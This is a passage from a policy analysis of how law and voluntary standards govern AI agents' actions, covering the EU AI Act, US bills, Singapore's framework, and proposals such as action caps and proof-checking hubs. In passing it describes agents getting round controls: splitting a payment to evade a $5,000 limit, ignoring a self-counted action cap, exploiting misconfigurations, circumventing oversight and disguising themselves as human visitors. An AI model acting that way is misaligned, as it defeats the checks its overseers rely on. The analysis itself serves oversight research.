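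So a company that sells or uses an agent in the EU today has no duty under the AI Act to log, gate or stop what the agent does. When the delayed high-risk duties take effect, Article 111 will apply them to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date. Agents may not stay exempt for long, because their providers often replace the underlying model.

### The claims agent and the hiring agent

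If the insurer with the $5,000 approval limit operated in the EU, its claims agent would not be high-risk. Annex III mentions insurance only for systems that assess risks and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Settling a property damage claim involves neither task, and it does not concern life or health insurance. Nannini and colleagues class a customer service agent as high-risk if it feeds into "credit/insurance decisions", but that shorthand is broader than the annex's text.

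The high-risk classification could still impose duties on the company that sold the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 in which the European Commission treats a general-purpose AI system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. The provider of a general office agent might therefore have to build in logging and a stop function, and the insurer would then have these controls even though its own use of the agent is not on the list.

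Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which already applies, restricts decisions that a company makes about people solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects. If a contract makes such a decision necessary, the person can still contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. A claimant underpaid by $2,400 could perhaps use this right, but only after noticing the error. The insurer would not have to hold the payment beforehand.

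Nannini and colleagues describe an agent for screening job applicants that ranks CVs, interviews candidates by chat, schedules meetings and drafts rejection emails. Annex III lists systems for recruiting and selecting people, including those that filter applications. The Act exempts systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, as this one does.

From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will therefore treat the two agents as follows:

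| Control | Claims agent | Hiring agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Permissions** | No duty | No duty by name, but the provider must protect the agent from manipulation, and limiting its tools is an obvious way to do so |
| **Approval gate** | No duty | No duty to approve each action, but a person must be able to override or reverse the agent's output |
| **Sandbox** | No duty | No duty by name |
| **Action log** | No duty | The provider must build automatic logging, and the employer must keep the logs for at least six months |
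| **Stop mechanism** | No duty | The provider must build one, and the employer must suspend use if it has reason to think the agent presents a risk |

Even for the hiring agent, these duties leave open whether a person must approve rejections before they are sent. If the agent ranks 400 applicants overnight and emails 350 rejections, a recruiter can stop it and overturn its ranking the next morning, but can't unsend the emails. Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to the agent's autonomy, and a regulator could argue that rejections should therefore wait for a person. An employer could answer that it can reverse a rejection by writing to the applicant again.

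The list of uses is also a poor guide to which actions are dangerous. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Annex III does not list running a shop, writing software or paying invoices, so an agent that does these things can move money or delete files without being classified as high-risk.

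### Whether the deployer must carry out the oversight

Gardhouse and colleagues go further in criticizing Article 14. The provider has to build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take, but in their reading the deployer does not have to carry out those measures. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, though they think this general duty does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight. They see the monitoring duty as passive observation, with suspension when a risk appears. The deployer would then have the lightest obligations even though it is the company closest to the agent's actions.

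The text of Article 26 supports this only in part. Its first paragraph requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that they follow the instructions. Article 13 requires those instructions to describe the human oversight measures. The third paragraph of Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That wording makes little sense unless the deployer is supposed to implement them. If the instructions for the hiring agent require a recruiter to confirm every rejection, an employer that lets the agent send rejections alone is not following them, and an authority could fine the employer.

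The criticism is stronger where the instructions are vague. If they state only that a trained person should supervise the agent "as appropriate", an employer could assign one recruiter to glance at a dashboard once a week and claim to have complied. The Act doesn't set a minimum for how often a person must check the agent or specify which actions must wait for approval. Providers have a commercial reason to require little supervision, because employers buy hiring agents to save recruiters' time. The Act can therefore bind a deployer to an approval gate only if the provider's instructions include one. No court has ruled on this, and none is likely to before the duties start.

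Gardhouse and colleagues also object that, whoever holds the duty, oversight under Article 14 depends on a person being able to follow what the system is doing and on its actions being possible to halt or reverse. An automatic kill switch works only if its designer has anticipated the events that should trigger it. Restoring an earlier state works only if there is a safe state to go back to, and there may be none after a payment or a published email. To make oversight workable, the system provider also needs detailed information about the underlying model, but the model's developer does not have to disclose enough. A legal duty to oversee cannot by itself make an agent's actions reversible, and whether people really check the actions they are asked to approve has to be tested.

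### Agents whose behaviour drifts

Nannini and colleagues reach a more drastic conclusion about some agents. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess whether it conforms to the EU AI Act. The system needs a new assessment if it later undergoes a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Changes that the provider planned for do not count.

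If the hiring agent remembers which candidates recruiters liked, after six months it might strongly favour graduates of two universities. If the provider can trace how the ranking changed, it can decide whether the change was within its plan or needs a fresh assessment. Otherwise, it cannot show that the agent in use is still the one it assessed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

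This would make the Act stricter towards some agents than Article 14 alone suggests, since they could not lawfully go on sale at all. No authority has yet applied this legal argument, though. The conclusion also depends on the word "untraceable", because good logs and records of each version might allow a provider to trace the drift, and the agent could then comply. The paper recommends starting with an inventory of every external action the agent can take, along with its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Many companies would not have such a list for an agent that can run arbitrary code.

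### The United States, South Korea and China

Congress has not passed a general law on controls for AI agents. The federal statute that comes closest to naming them is the E-SIGN Act of 2000, which defines an "electronic agent" as a program that initiates an action or responds to records without human review at the time. Under the Act, a court cannot refuse to recognise a contract merely because such an agent took part in making it, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. This gives companies a reason to control what their agents agree to, but the Act does not require any particular control.

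Recent federal policy has relied on voluntary measures. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an executive order under which federal agencies review new frontier models if the developers agree. Some US states have passed laws that apply to frontier developers.

South Korea began applying duties of this kind before the EU, when its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 34 requires companies that offer "high-impact" AI to manage its risks, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records of what they did. The category includes AI used for judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan screening. Because these are only examples, a claims decision might qualify in South Korea even though it does not in the EU.

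The Korean Act has no separate rule for agents. Its maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and a company that neglects Article 34 risks the fine only after ignoring an order to correct the problem. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year on fines. In the earlier example, the company loses $55,000 a year by installing a gate, so even a maximum fine every year would not persuade it to install one.

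China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. A provider that finds a user doing something illegal must warn the user or restrict the service, keep records and report the matter. The Measures contain no rule specifically for agents and do not cover a company that uses an agent only for its own internal work. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 is more relevant to agents' actions. It lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights, and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. As with the European data protection rule, these rights belong to the person affected, who can use them only if they know the decision was made.

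### A cap on unsupervised actions

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row before a human steps in. A developer or deployer would submit this limit to a regulator, along with the set of actions the agent may take on its own and evidence that shorter sequences have been safe. The regulator would then decide whether to approve the agent for use.

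Osogami, a researcher at IBM, is concerned with human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe. Many laws treat the computing power used to train a model as a sign of danger, but an agent may owe much of its ability to computation done while it is in use. Watching for dangerous conditions in the outside world is impractical because nobody knows what all of them would be. The agent's own actions are easier to observe. People can exclude plainly dangerous actions from the permitted set, but many individually harmless actions could still add up to something harmful.

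The cap rises one step at a time. If enough evidence shows that every sequence of *T* − 1 actions carries very low risk, whatever the starting conditions, the regulator treats sequences of *T* actions as low-risk and permits them. Once those longer sequences have a long enough record of their own, the cap can move to *T* + 1. When several agents work together, Osogami would count the whole group's actions. The count could leave out steps with no outside effect, such as a model's reasoning text.

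The condition of "enough evidence" is hard to meet. An agent with only ten permitted actions has 100,000 possible sequences of five actions and ten billion possible sequences of ten. Nobody could test them all, so the regulator would have to generalise from a sample.

A more basic objection is that the number of actions is a poor measure of harm. The claims agent could look up a thousand policies without hurting anyone and then make one disastrous payment. The count also depends on when it restarts and how an action is defined. If settling a claim takes four actions and the count restarts with each claim, a cap of four would let the agent settle ten thousand claims overnight. A coding agent can write a script that performs thousands of operations and run it with a single command.

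Osogami accepts that length does not directly measure risk, but replies that the number of dangerous sequences grows as longer ones become possible. Osogami also says that if a coding agent's set of actions is so open-ended that nobody can ensure each one is safe, the agent is "not yet fit for deployment". That answer is consistent, but it would probably rule out many current coding agents. Osogami intends the rule to slow the spread of autonomy and offers it as a starting point. The proposal has no solution for separate agents that cause harm together by chance.

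The suggested enforcement is also weak. Osogami would have the agent count its own actions and shut itself down at the limit, possibly because its objective rewards this. If the agent can miscount or ignore the limit, this is not technical enforcement. It would be fairly simple to have the software that carries out the agent's requests do the counting instead.

### Proof before an irreversible act

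*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes controlling AI agents the way institutions control powerful people. A doctor may think freely about a patient, but she cannot prescribe a controlled substance without a valid registration and other evidence from independent bodies. The paper is a technical design, not a draft statute, but a legislature could make it a mandate by legally requiring such evidence for certain acts.

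In this design, the agent cannot carry out a high-risk action itself. It first declares the action to a separate program, the hub, which gives the request a unique identifier and lists the proofs it needs. The agent collects these from independent sources, each of which checks one fact and signs its answer with a cryptographic key that the agent does not have. The signed answer includes the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent cannot reuse it for another request or present it late. The hub checks the signatures, applies a fixed rule, and refuses the request if anything is missing.

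For example, the hub lets an agent release new software only if the tests have passed and covered at least 80% of the code, two people have approved the change, no review comments are open, and a security scan has found no serious vulnerabilities. For the insurer, the hub might require proof that the policy is in force, the repair estimate is the latest one, and a person with the right authority has approved the amount. The hub then records its decision in a log that outsiders can check and nobody can alter without being detected.

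Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that an agent could pursue a harmful goal through steps that are each legitimate. If the $5,000 limit applies only to single payments, a claims agent could evade it by paying a $7,200 claim in two instalments of $3,600, each with a valid proof. The insurer could amend the rule to count the total paid on each claim, but it would have to anticipate the trick. Salfeld-Nebgen replies that human institutions share this weakness, since a doctor can also write a formally correct prescription for a bad purpose, and recommends human review of unusual patterns to supplement the proofs.

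The hub verifies who vouched for the estimate but not whether it is right, so a wrong estimate can also carry a valid signature. The expiry time reduces the risk of outdated approvals but does not remove it. Where facts can change suddenly, Salfeld-Nebgen, like Bhadane and colleagues, therefore suggests a last check just before the action.

A law of this kind would be much closer to technical enforcement than Article 14, because the act could not go ahead without the evidence. The hard part would be deciding which acts to cover. Salfeld-Nebgen leaves that decision to each organisation and warns that collecting proofs is too slow and costly for routine, high-volume work. If the legislature also left it to companies, a careless company could label very few acts as high-risk. If the legislature wrote a list, the list could become outdated. Existing rules for prescriptions suggest that a narrow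 list for one profession is workable, but they don't show that a general list for all agents would be. Salfeld-Nebgen's paper describes a proof-of-concept program and reports no trial in a working business.

### Compulsory audits of frontier developers

The proposal with the most political support, the Great American AI Act, would regulate companies' conduct and only indirectly agents' actions. US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Section 112 would require frontier developers to obtain a form of third-party audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the audits would take place twice a year.

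On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require an annual audit instead. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "large" frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, over three years, has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Such a developer would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and hire an outside auditor to check that it had. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, apart from the audit fee. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation per day.

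An assessor licensed by the Commerce Department would also judge whether precautions are adequate at developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. The assessor would have access to unredacted records at any time and, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend a whole model's development, release or internal use, but this power does not cover single actions. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it.

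The bill would make a developer's own written commitments legally binding. If a developer's framework stated that its internal agents run only in a sandbox, the developer would have to keep them there, and an auditor would check. But a developer that promised less would have less to comply with, which is the main weakness of auditing a company against its own rules. To address this, the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and licensed assessors would judge whether the largest developers' precautions are adequate, as well as whether they comply.

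Neither answer is complete. The bill's topics for a framework include risk thresholds, model-weight security and incident response, but not permissions, approval gates or logs for agents. Assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a developer could argue that the benefits of a popular model are enormous. The developer would also choose and pay its assessor. But the assessor would have some reason to be strict, because it could lose its licence for verifying a model that turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy.

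The audits would not cover most companies that use agents. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) makes this point about the June draft, and the spending thresholds in the July bill have the same effect. The insurer would have no new duty. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. This definition includes cyberattacks and thefts that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, but not thousands of small errors in insurance claims. Osogami's criticism of training computation as a measure of danger also applies here, since a smaller model that reasons for longer could fall below the threshold.

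CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill's audit requirement. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release; that draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The July bill would override new state duties only on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and would leave states free to regulate how companies use AI.

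After the Hugging Face break-in, Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the bill, wanted to add language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). Depending on its wording, the amendment could have required a sandbox. Subramanyam also pressed for a committee to consider the bill in September, but early that month LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed its 23 July referral to two House committees as the latest step. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer and that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus in Congress as elusive.

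## How voluntary standards acquire legal force

No law covered so far would require the insurer to hold a payment until a senior employee has approved it, but Singapore's voluntary framework for agents recommends almost exactly that. Such advice carries no penalty, but a court, a regulator, a customer or a later statute can make it binding. If that happened reliably, claim (d), that nothing short of a mandate works as well, would be much weaker.

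### What the voluntary texts say about actions

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. According to her ministry's notice, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), no other country had a comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. The current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) by the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), dates from May.

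The framework advises companies to define which actions need a person's approval. It suggests high-stakes actions and irreversible ones such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. It also suggests requiring approval for unusual behaviour, such as an agent picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. If no supervisor is available, or the agent tries something that no approval policy covers, the software should block the action by default.

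IMDA also prefers technical enforcement to instructions, so a company that doesn't want an agent to use a tool should make the tool unavailable. To catch reviewers who approve by reflex, the company should track how long they take and how often they reject or change an action, because a very low rejection rate is a warning sign.

All of this is advice, much of it phrased as "organisations should consider". The framework includes case studies from companies that follow some of it. Dayos, a software company, lets its IT support agent resolve 60% of tickets alone, requires an engineer's approval for another 30%, and keeps the agent away from the riskiest 10%. Tencent's coding agent asks for approval before it runs a command, but one approval can cover all later uses of that command in a project, unless monitoring software flags a use as suspicious. The companies volunteered these examples, which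 show that the controls are workable but not that they are common.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is much more general. It advises organisations to govern, map, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems. It recommends having a way to deactivate a system that strays from its intended use, but doesn't specify which of an agent's actions should wait for approval.

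NIST launched a programme on agents in February 2026 with *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. On the programme's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST promises "voluntary guidelines" to inform industry-led standards, along with support for open protocols and research on how agents prove their identity. The work is still at an early stage. In late October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out design principles for one part of it.

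The most specific American text is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) comes from the standards agency, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. Its title reflects an executive order of 29 September that told federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*

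The document contains ten voluntary practices. Developers should limit each agent's access to what its task requires, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and build in ways to stop it quickly. They should also expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities" and notify the government of incidents. The practices may apply to deployers too, but a deployer such as an insurer that buys an AI agent to handle claims is not their main audience.

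ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023, is a standard for managing a company's AI work as a whole. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets it. Its annex lists 38 reference controls, including event logs while a system is in use, but a company may leave out a control if it justifies the omission. The certificate therefore covers how the company manages its AI and does not guarantee any particular control on an agent's actions.

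### Turning a norm into a rule that software can apply

An organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent has no meaningful controls at the moment it acts. Christopher Koch, an independent researcher, makes this point in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* and proposes a five-step method for closing the gap. A company first extracts the aim of a norm, such as "access must be authorised and auditable". It then rewrites that aim as a candidate control with seven parts:

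*κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩*

For the insurer's rule on large payouts, the parts might be as follows:

| Part | Meaning | The claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Who acts | The agent |
| *x* | The type of action | Paying a claim |
| *r* | What the action affects | The insurer's bank account |
| *φ* | The condition to check | The latest estimate is below $5,000, or a senior employee has approved the amount |
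| *δ* | The decision | Pay if the condition holds, otherwise send the claim to a senior employee |
| *ε* | The evidence | A record of the estimate, the approval and the time |
| *o* | The accountable owner | The head of claims |

The third step is to judge whether software can enforce the rule while the agent runs. Koch's criteria favour runtime enforcement when the harm must be prevented rather than remedied, the software can observe the relevant facts, the rule is precise and needs little judgment, mistakes are hard to undo, and the result leaves clear evidence. The payout rule does well on all five. The fourth step assigns the control to a layer: the company's policy, the system's design, live checks or later audits. The last step names the evidence and the owner, because nobody can audit the rule without them.

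Some norms are hard to check automatically. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, it is easy to check that a supplier is on the approved list, but "supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable, and contestable" is too open-ended for an automatic check. Koch leaves it to careful design, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. Requirements about proportionality or effects on society are hard to check for the same reason. A company that turned such norms into a rule might enforce something else. For instance, an insurer could define fairness as paying every district the same share of its estimates and overlook that the estimates were biased.

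The method is untested. Koch worked from public summaries of the ISO standards and calls for trials on real agents. Still, the method helps explain why the routes below differ so much in what they cover. A court or a customer can check whether a payment waited for approval much more easily than whether a company "considered" oversight.

### Who can enforce each route

| Route | Who can enforce it | Against whom | What it can reach |
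|---|---|---|---|
| **Negligence** | Anyone the agent harmed | The provider, the deployer or both | A single action, after the harm |
| **EU harmonised standards** | National authorities, and in some cases the EU's AI Office | Providers of high-risk systems | The system's design and documents, and single actions if the standard specifies a control for them |
| **EU Code of Practice** | The AI Office | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Mostly risk assessments and reports |
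| **Safe harbours** | The company being sued, as a defence | The person or official suing it | The company's risk programme |
| **State frontier laws** | State officials | Large frontier developers | Whatever the developer's own framework promises |
| **Consumer protection** | The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | Companies that misled their customers | Any control a company promised, including one on a single action |
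| **Procurement** | The buyer | The supplier | Any control the contract names |
| **Insurance** | The insurer | The policyholder | Any control the application or policy names |

### Negligence and the autonomy defence

If an insurer's AI agent underpaid a claimant, she could sue the insurer for negligence. She would have to show that the insurer owed her reasonable care, failed to provide it, and thereby caused her loss. Her lawyer could cite Singapore's framework as evidence that a careful company holds payments for approval. The framework would not bind the court, but it could influence what the jury considered reasonable.

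American courts already use voluntary standards this way. In *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2002), a girl broke her leg on a school's climbing equipment. The trial judge kept national playground safety guidelines from the jury because the school district had never adopted them. South Carolina's Supreme Court held that the jury should have heard about the guidelines, since such standards can help show what reasonable care requires.

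Following industry custom does not always protect a company from liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios at the time. A court could likewise decide that an approval gate was cheap and available, and that every insurer without one was negligent.

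That courts will apply this reasoning to agents is still a prediction. The law firm Baker McKenzie finds that few American laws or rulings mention AI agents. It expects courts and regulators to look to the people and companies behind an agent, and advises clients to build in authority limits, approval points and logs now. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks* similarly argues that following Singapore's recommendations will help a company answer allegations of poor risk management. Both firms sell advice on the subject, but the playground case suggests that their reasoning is sound.

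An AI agent's permissions could also matter under the law of agency, which governs when one party's acts bind another. Baker McKenzie notes that responsibility can depend on the authority a company gave or appeared to give. An insurer that gave its AI agent unlimited access to the company bank account would struggle to argue that an excessive payment was unauthorised.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, removes one possible defence for anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. These defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, they may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

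If the insurer were in California, it could not blame an underpayment on the agent's independence, but it could blame the garage that supplied a wrong estimate. The claimant would still have to prove that the insurer was careless. The law makes a missing gate harder to excuse and a good log more useful to whichever side it supports, but it does not require anyone to install a gate.

A tribunal has rejected a similar argument without relying on such a statute. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's small-claims tribunal disagreed. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. The ruling does not bind other courts, and a chatbot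 that misinforms customers is a simpler case than an agent that moves money.

### European standards and the Code of Practice

In the EU, a technical standard can acquire legal force before anyone suffers harm. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard for a legal requirement. Their committee drafts it, and the Commission, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. After that, a product that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but then it has to show that its method meets those requirements.

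In the EU, voluntary standards for toys already have legal effects. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission*, that the public had a right to see several harmonised standards, most of them for toys, because such standards form part of EU law through their legal effects. Private standards bodies had written them, and following them was formally voluntary.

If a standard for human oversight required an approval gate, where an agent must wait for a person before any irreversible action, most providers of high-risk agents would probably comply, since that would be the easiest way to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. But the standard could instead require only a documented oversight plan. Gardhouse and colleagues give the accuracy standard as an example of this weaker approach. It sets out general measures and methods but no threshold at which an agent is accurate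 enough to sell.

Enforcement of the high-risk rules also relies heavily on companies' judgment. Providers decide whether their system is high-risk and, in most cases, assess for themselves whether it conforms. Deciding whether a system is high-risk is often difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study of 106 uses of AI in which nearly 40% had no clear classification. National authorities can challenge a provider later, and the Commission's AI Office takes over when the same company made both the system and its underlying model.

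Providers of general-purpose models can instead rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, although the code does not carry the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. The code appeared in July 2025, and Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused to sign, but the Act's duties still apply to it, so it must show compliance another way.

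For the most capable models, a signatory must give the AI Office a framework for managing systemic risks and, by the time it releases a model, a report on that model's tests and safeguards. The AI Office can question these documents and, since August 2026, the Commission can fine providers that break the underlying duties. The code is much weaker on agents' actions. It mentions identifying agents and monitoring incidents as possible safeguards, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it does not require them. The provider chooses the safeguards it considers appropriate and justifies the choice.

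### Safe harbours in state law

American state legislatures sometimes reward companies for following a voluntary framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of intentional misuses, such as building AI to encourage self-harm. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through internal review while substantially complying with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, so this defence would not affect a claimant's negligence case.

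A 2018 Ohio law gives a company a defence against certain private lawsuits over a data breach if its written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised standard, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A company whose AI agent leaked customer records could try to use this defence. Colorado's AI Act, as first passed in 2024, offered a defence to companies that followed ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's AI framework and corrected their violations, but legislators postponed the act before it took effect.

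A safe harbour gives companies a reason to adopt a standard, but it is only as demanding as that standard. Koch argues that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework without controlling its agent's actions. If so, it might still qualify for the legal protection. People harmed by the agent would then be worse off than under ordinary negligence law, where they could at least argue that the organisation lacked such controls. A safe harbour that required a specific control, such as an approval record for every payment above a limit, would avoid that problem.

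### State laws that bind developers to their own frameworks

Several frontier developers had published safety frameworks before any law required it. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) now requires the largest frontier developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and the attorney general enforces it (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

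Under SB 53, a developer must explain in its framework how it incorporates national and international standards and how it manages catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. A developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. Like the proposed FRONTIER Act, SB 53 can therefore govern an agent's actions only if the developer has made a specific promise about them.

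The developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalties are modest too. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Because the law's main duties cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million, the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of a covered company's revenue. The amendments also exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, and removed risk assessments of internally used models from public disclosure, so the state receives only confidential summaries of them.

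Smaller developers and ordinary deployers have no duty to publish a framework. The California Legislature acknowledges in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and that further legislation may then be necessary. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also regulates large frontier developers. Illinois has also passed a law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as combining transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the three laws would require the insurer to have a gate.

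### Broken promises, contracts and insurance

A company can create a legal obligation for itself by advertising a control. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, including false claims about security. In 2012 it sued the hotel group Wyndham, whose privacy policy promised "industry standard practices", after hackers stole guests' payment card details. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2015 that the FTC could also treat poor security as an unfair practice. Wyndham then settled and agreed to annual audits against the card industry's private security standard, which made that standard binding on the company.

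If a vendor told insurers that its claims agent never pays more than $5,000 without approval, and the agent then paid more than that without approval, the FTC could bring a similar case. A promise of "responsible AI" would be much harder to prove false. Here too, companies have a reason to promise less. Customers cannot sue under the FTC Act, but state consumer laws sometimes let them sue.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). A subpoena demands information and doesn't establish that either company broke the law. It is still uncertain whether the agency would treat a public safety pledge as a promise to consumers.

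A buyer can make a specific standard binding by writing it into a contract. US defence contracts require suppliers that handle certain sensitive information to follow NIST SP 800-171, which includes access limits and audit logs. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had not met cybersecurity requirements in its government contracts. The university did not admit liability, but the settlement shows that ignoring guidance from NIST can be expensive even though the agency has no power to issue fines.

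IMDA recommends that companies buying agents use their contracts in a similar way. It advises them to settle who is responsible for security and performance, and to ask suppliers for restricted access keys, a separate identity for each agent and logs of its tool calls. The insurer could refuse to buy a claims agent that lacks these features. This works for buyers with enough bargaining power, but an underpaid claimant is not a party to the contract and usually could not enforce it.

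Website owners have tried to limit what other companies' agents can do on their sites. Baker McKenzie describes a marketplace that sued the developer of an AI browser agent, alleging that the agent entered password-protected pages through customers' accounts and disguised itself as a human visitor. A district court temporarily barred the agent and rejected, at that stage, the argument that it automatically had the same right of access as its user. The order is on hold during an appeal. If it is upheld, a website's rules could restrict individual agent actions that the user has permitted.

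Insurers can make controls a condition of cover. In 2022 Travelers asked a court to cancel a cyber policy held by International Control Services, a manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but Travelers alleged that it used this only to protect its firewall. The company agreed to the cancellation, so the court never ruled on the allegation. An insurer could ask about approval gates in the same way. But it might discover a false answer only after a loss, and cancelling the policy could leave victims with less money to recover.

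### Whether standards prepare the way for law or delay it

On one reading of this record, legislators build on work already done for voluntary standards. SB 53 requires a kind of document that developers had already learned to write, and the Texas legislature used NIST's guidance instead of writing its own. Voluntary standards are also easier to correct than statutes. IMDA revised its framework four months after launching it, using feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA could drop a recommended checkpoint from the next version if it exhausted reviewers without catching errors.

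Critics reply that the regulated companies also do much of the drafting. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the European committee drafting the AI standards is made up largely of industry members. Academics and civil society groups may take part, but many lack the money or do not know about the process. The Code of Practice involved a broader group, with more than a thousand participants and independent experts as chairs, but the AI Act gave model providers the leading role.

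The paper also reports concerns that several large American developers had privileged access near the end of the drafting. Its source is an article that one of its own authors co-wrote, so it doesn't independently confirm those concerns. The code's loose wording is better evidence, because it gives providers considerable freedom to choose the safeguards they consider appropriate, whoever drafted the text.

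The evidence is firmer that relying on standards can delay a law. The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023. When Gardhouse and colleagues wrote their paper, they expected the standards in the last quarter of 2026, after the original August deadline for most high-risk duties. The Digital Omnibus postponed those duties and cites the late standards as a reason. This history does not show that companies stalled on purpose, because writing standards for a new technology is slow anyway. Whatever the cause, the hiring agent's provider goes longer without a legal duty to build in a log or a stop function.

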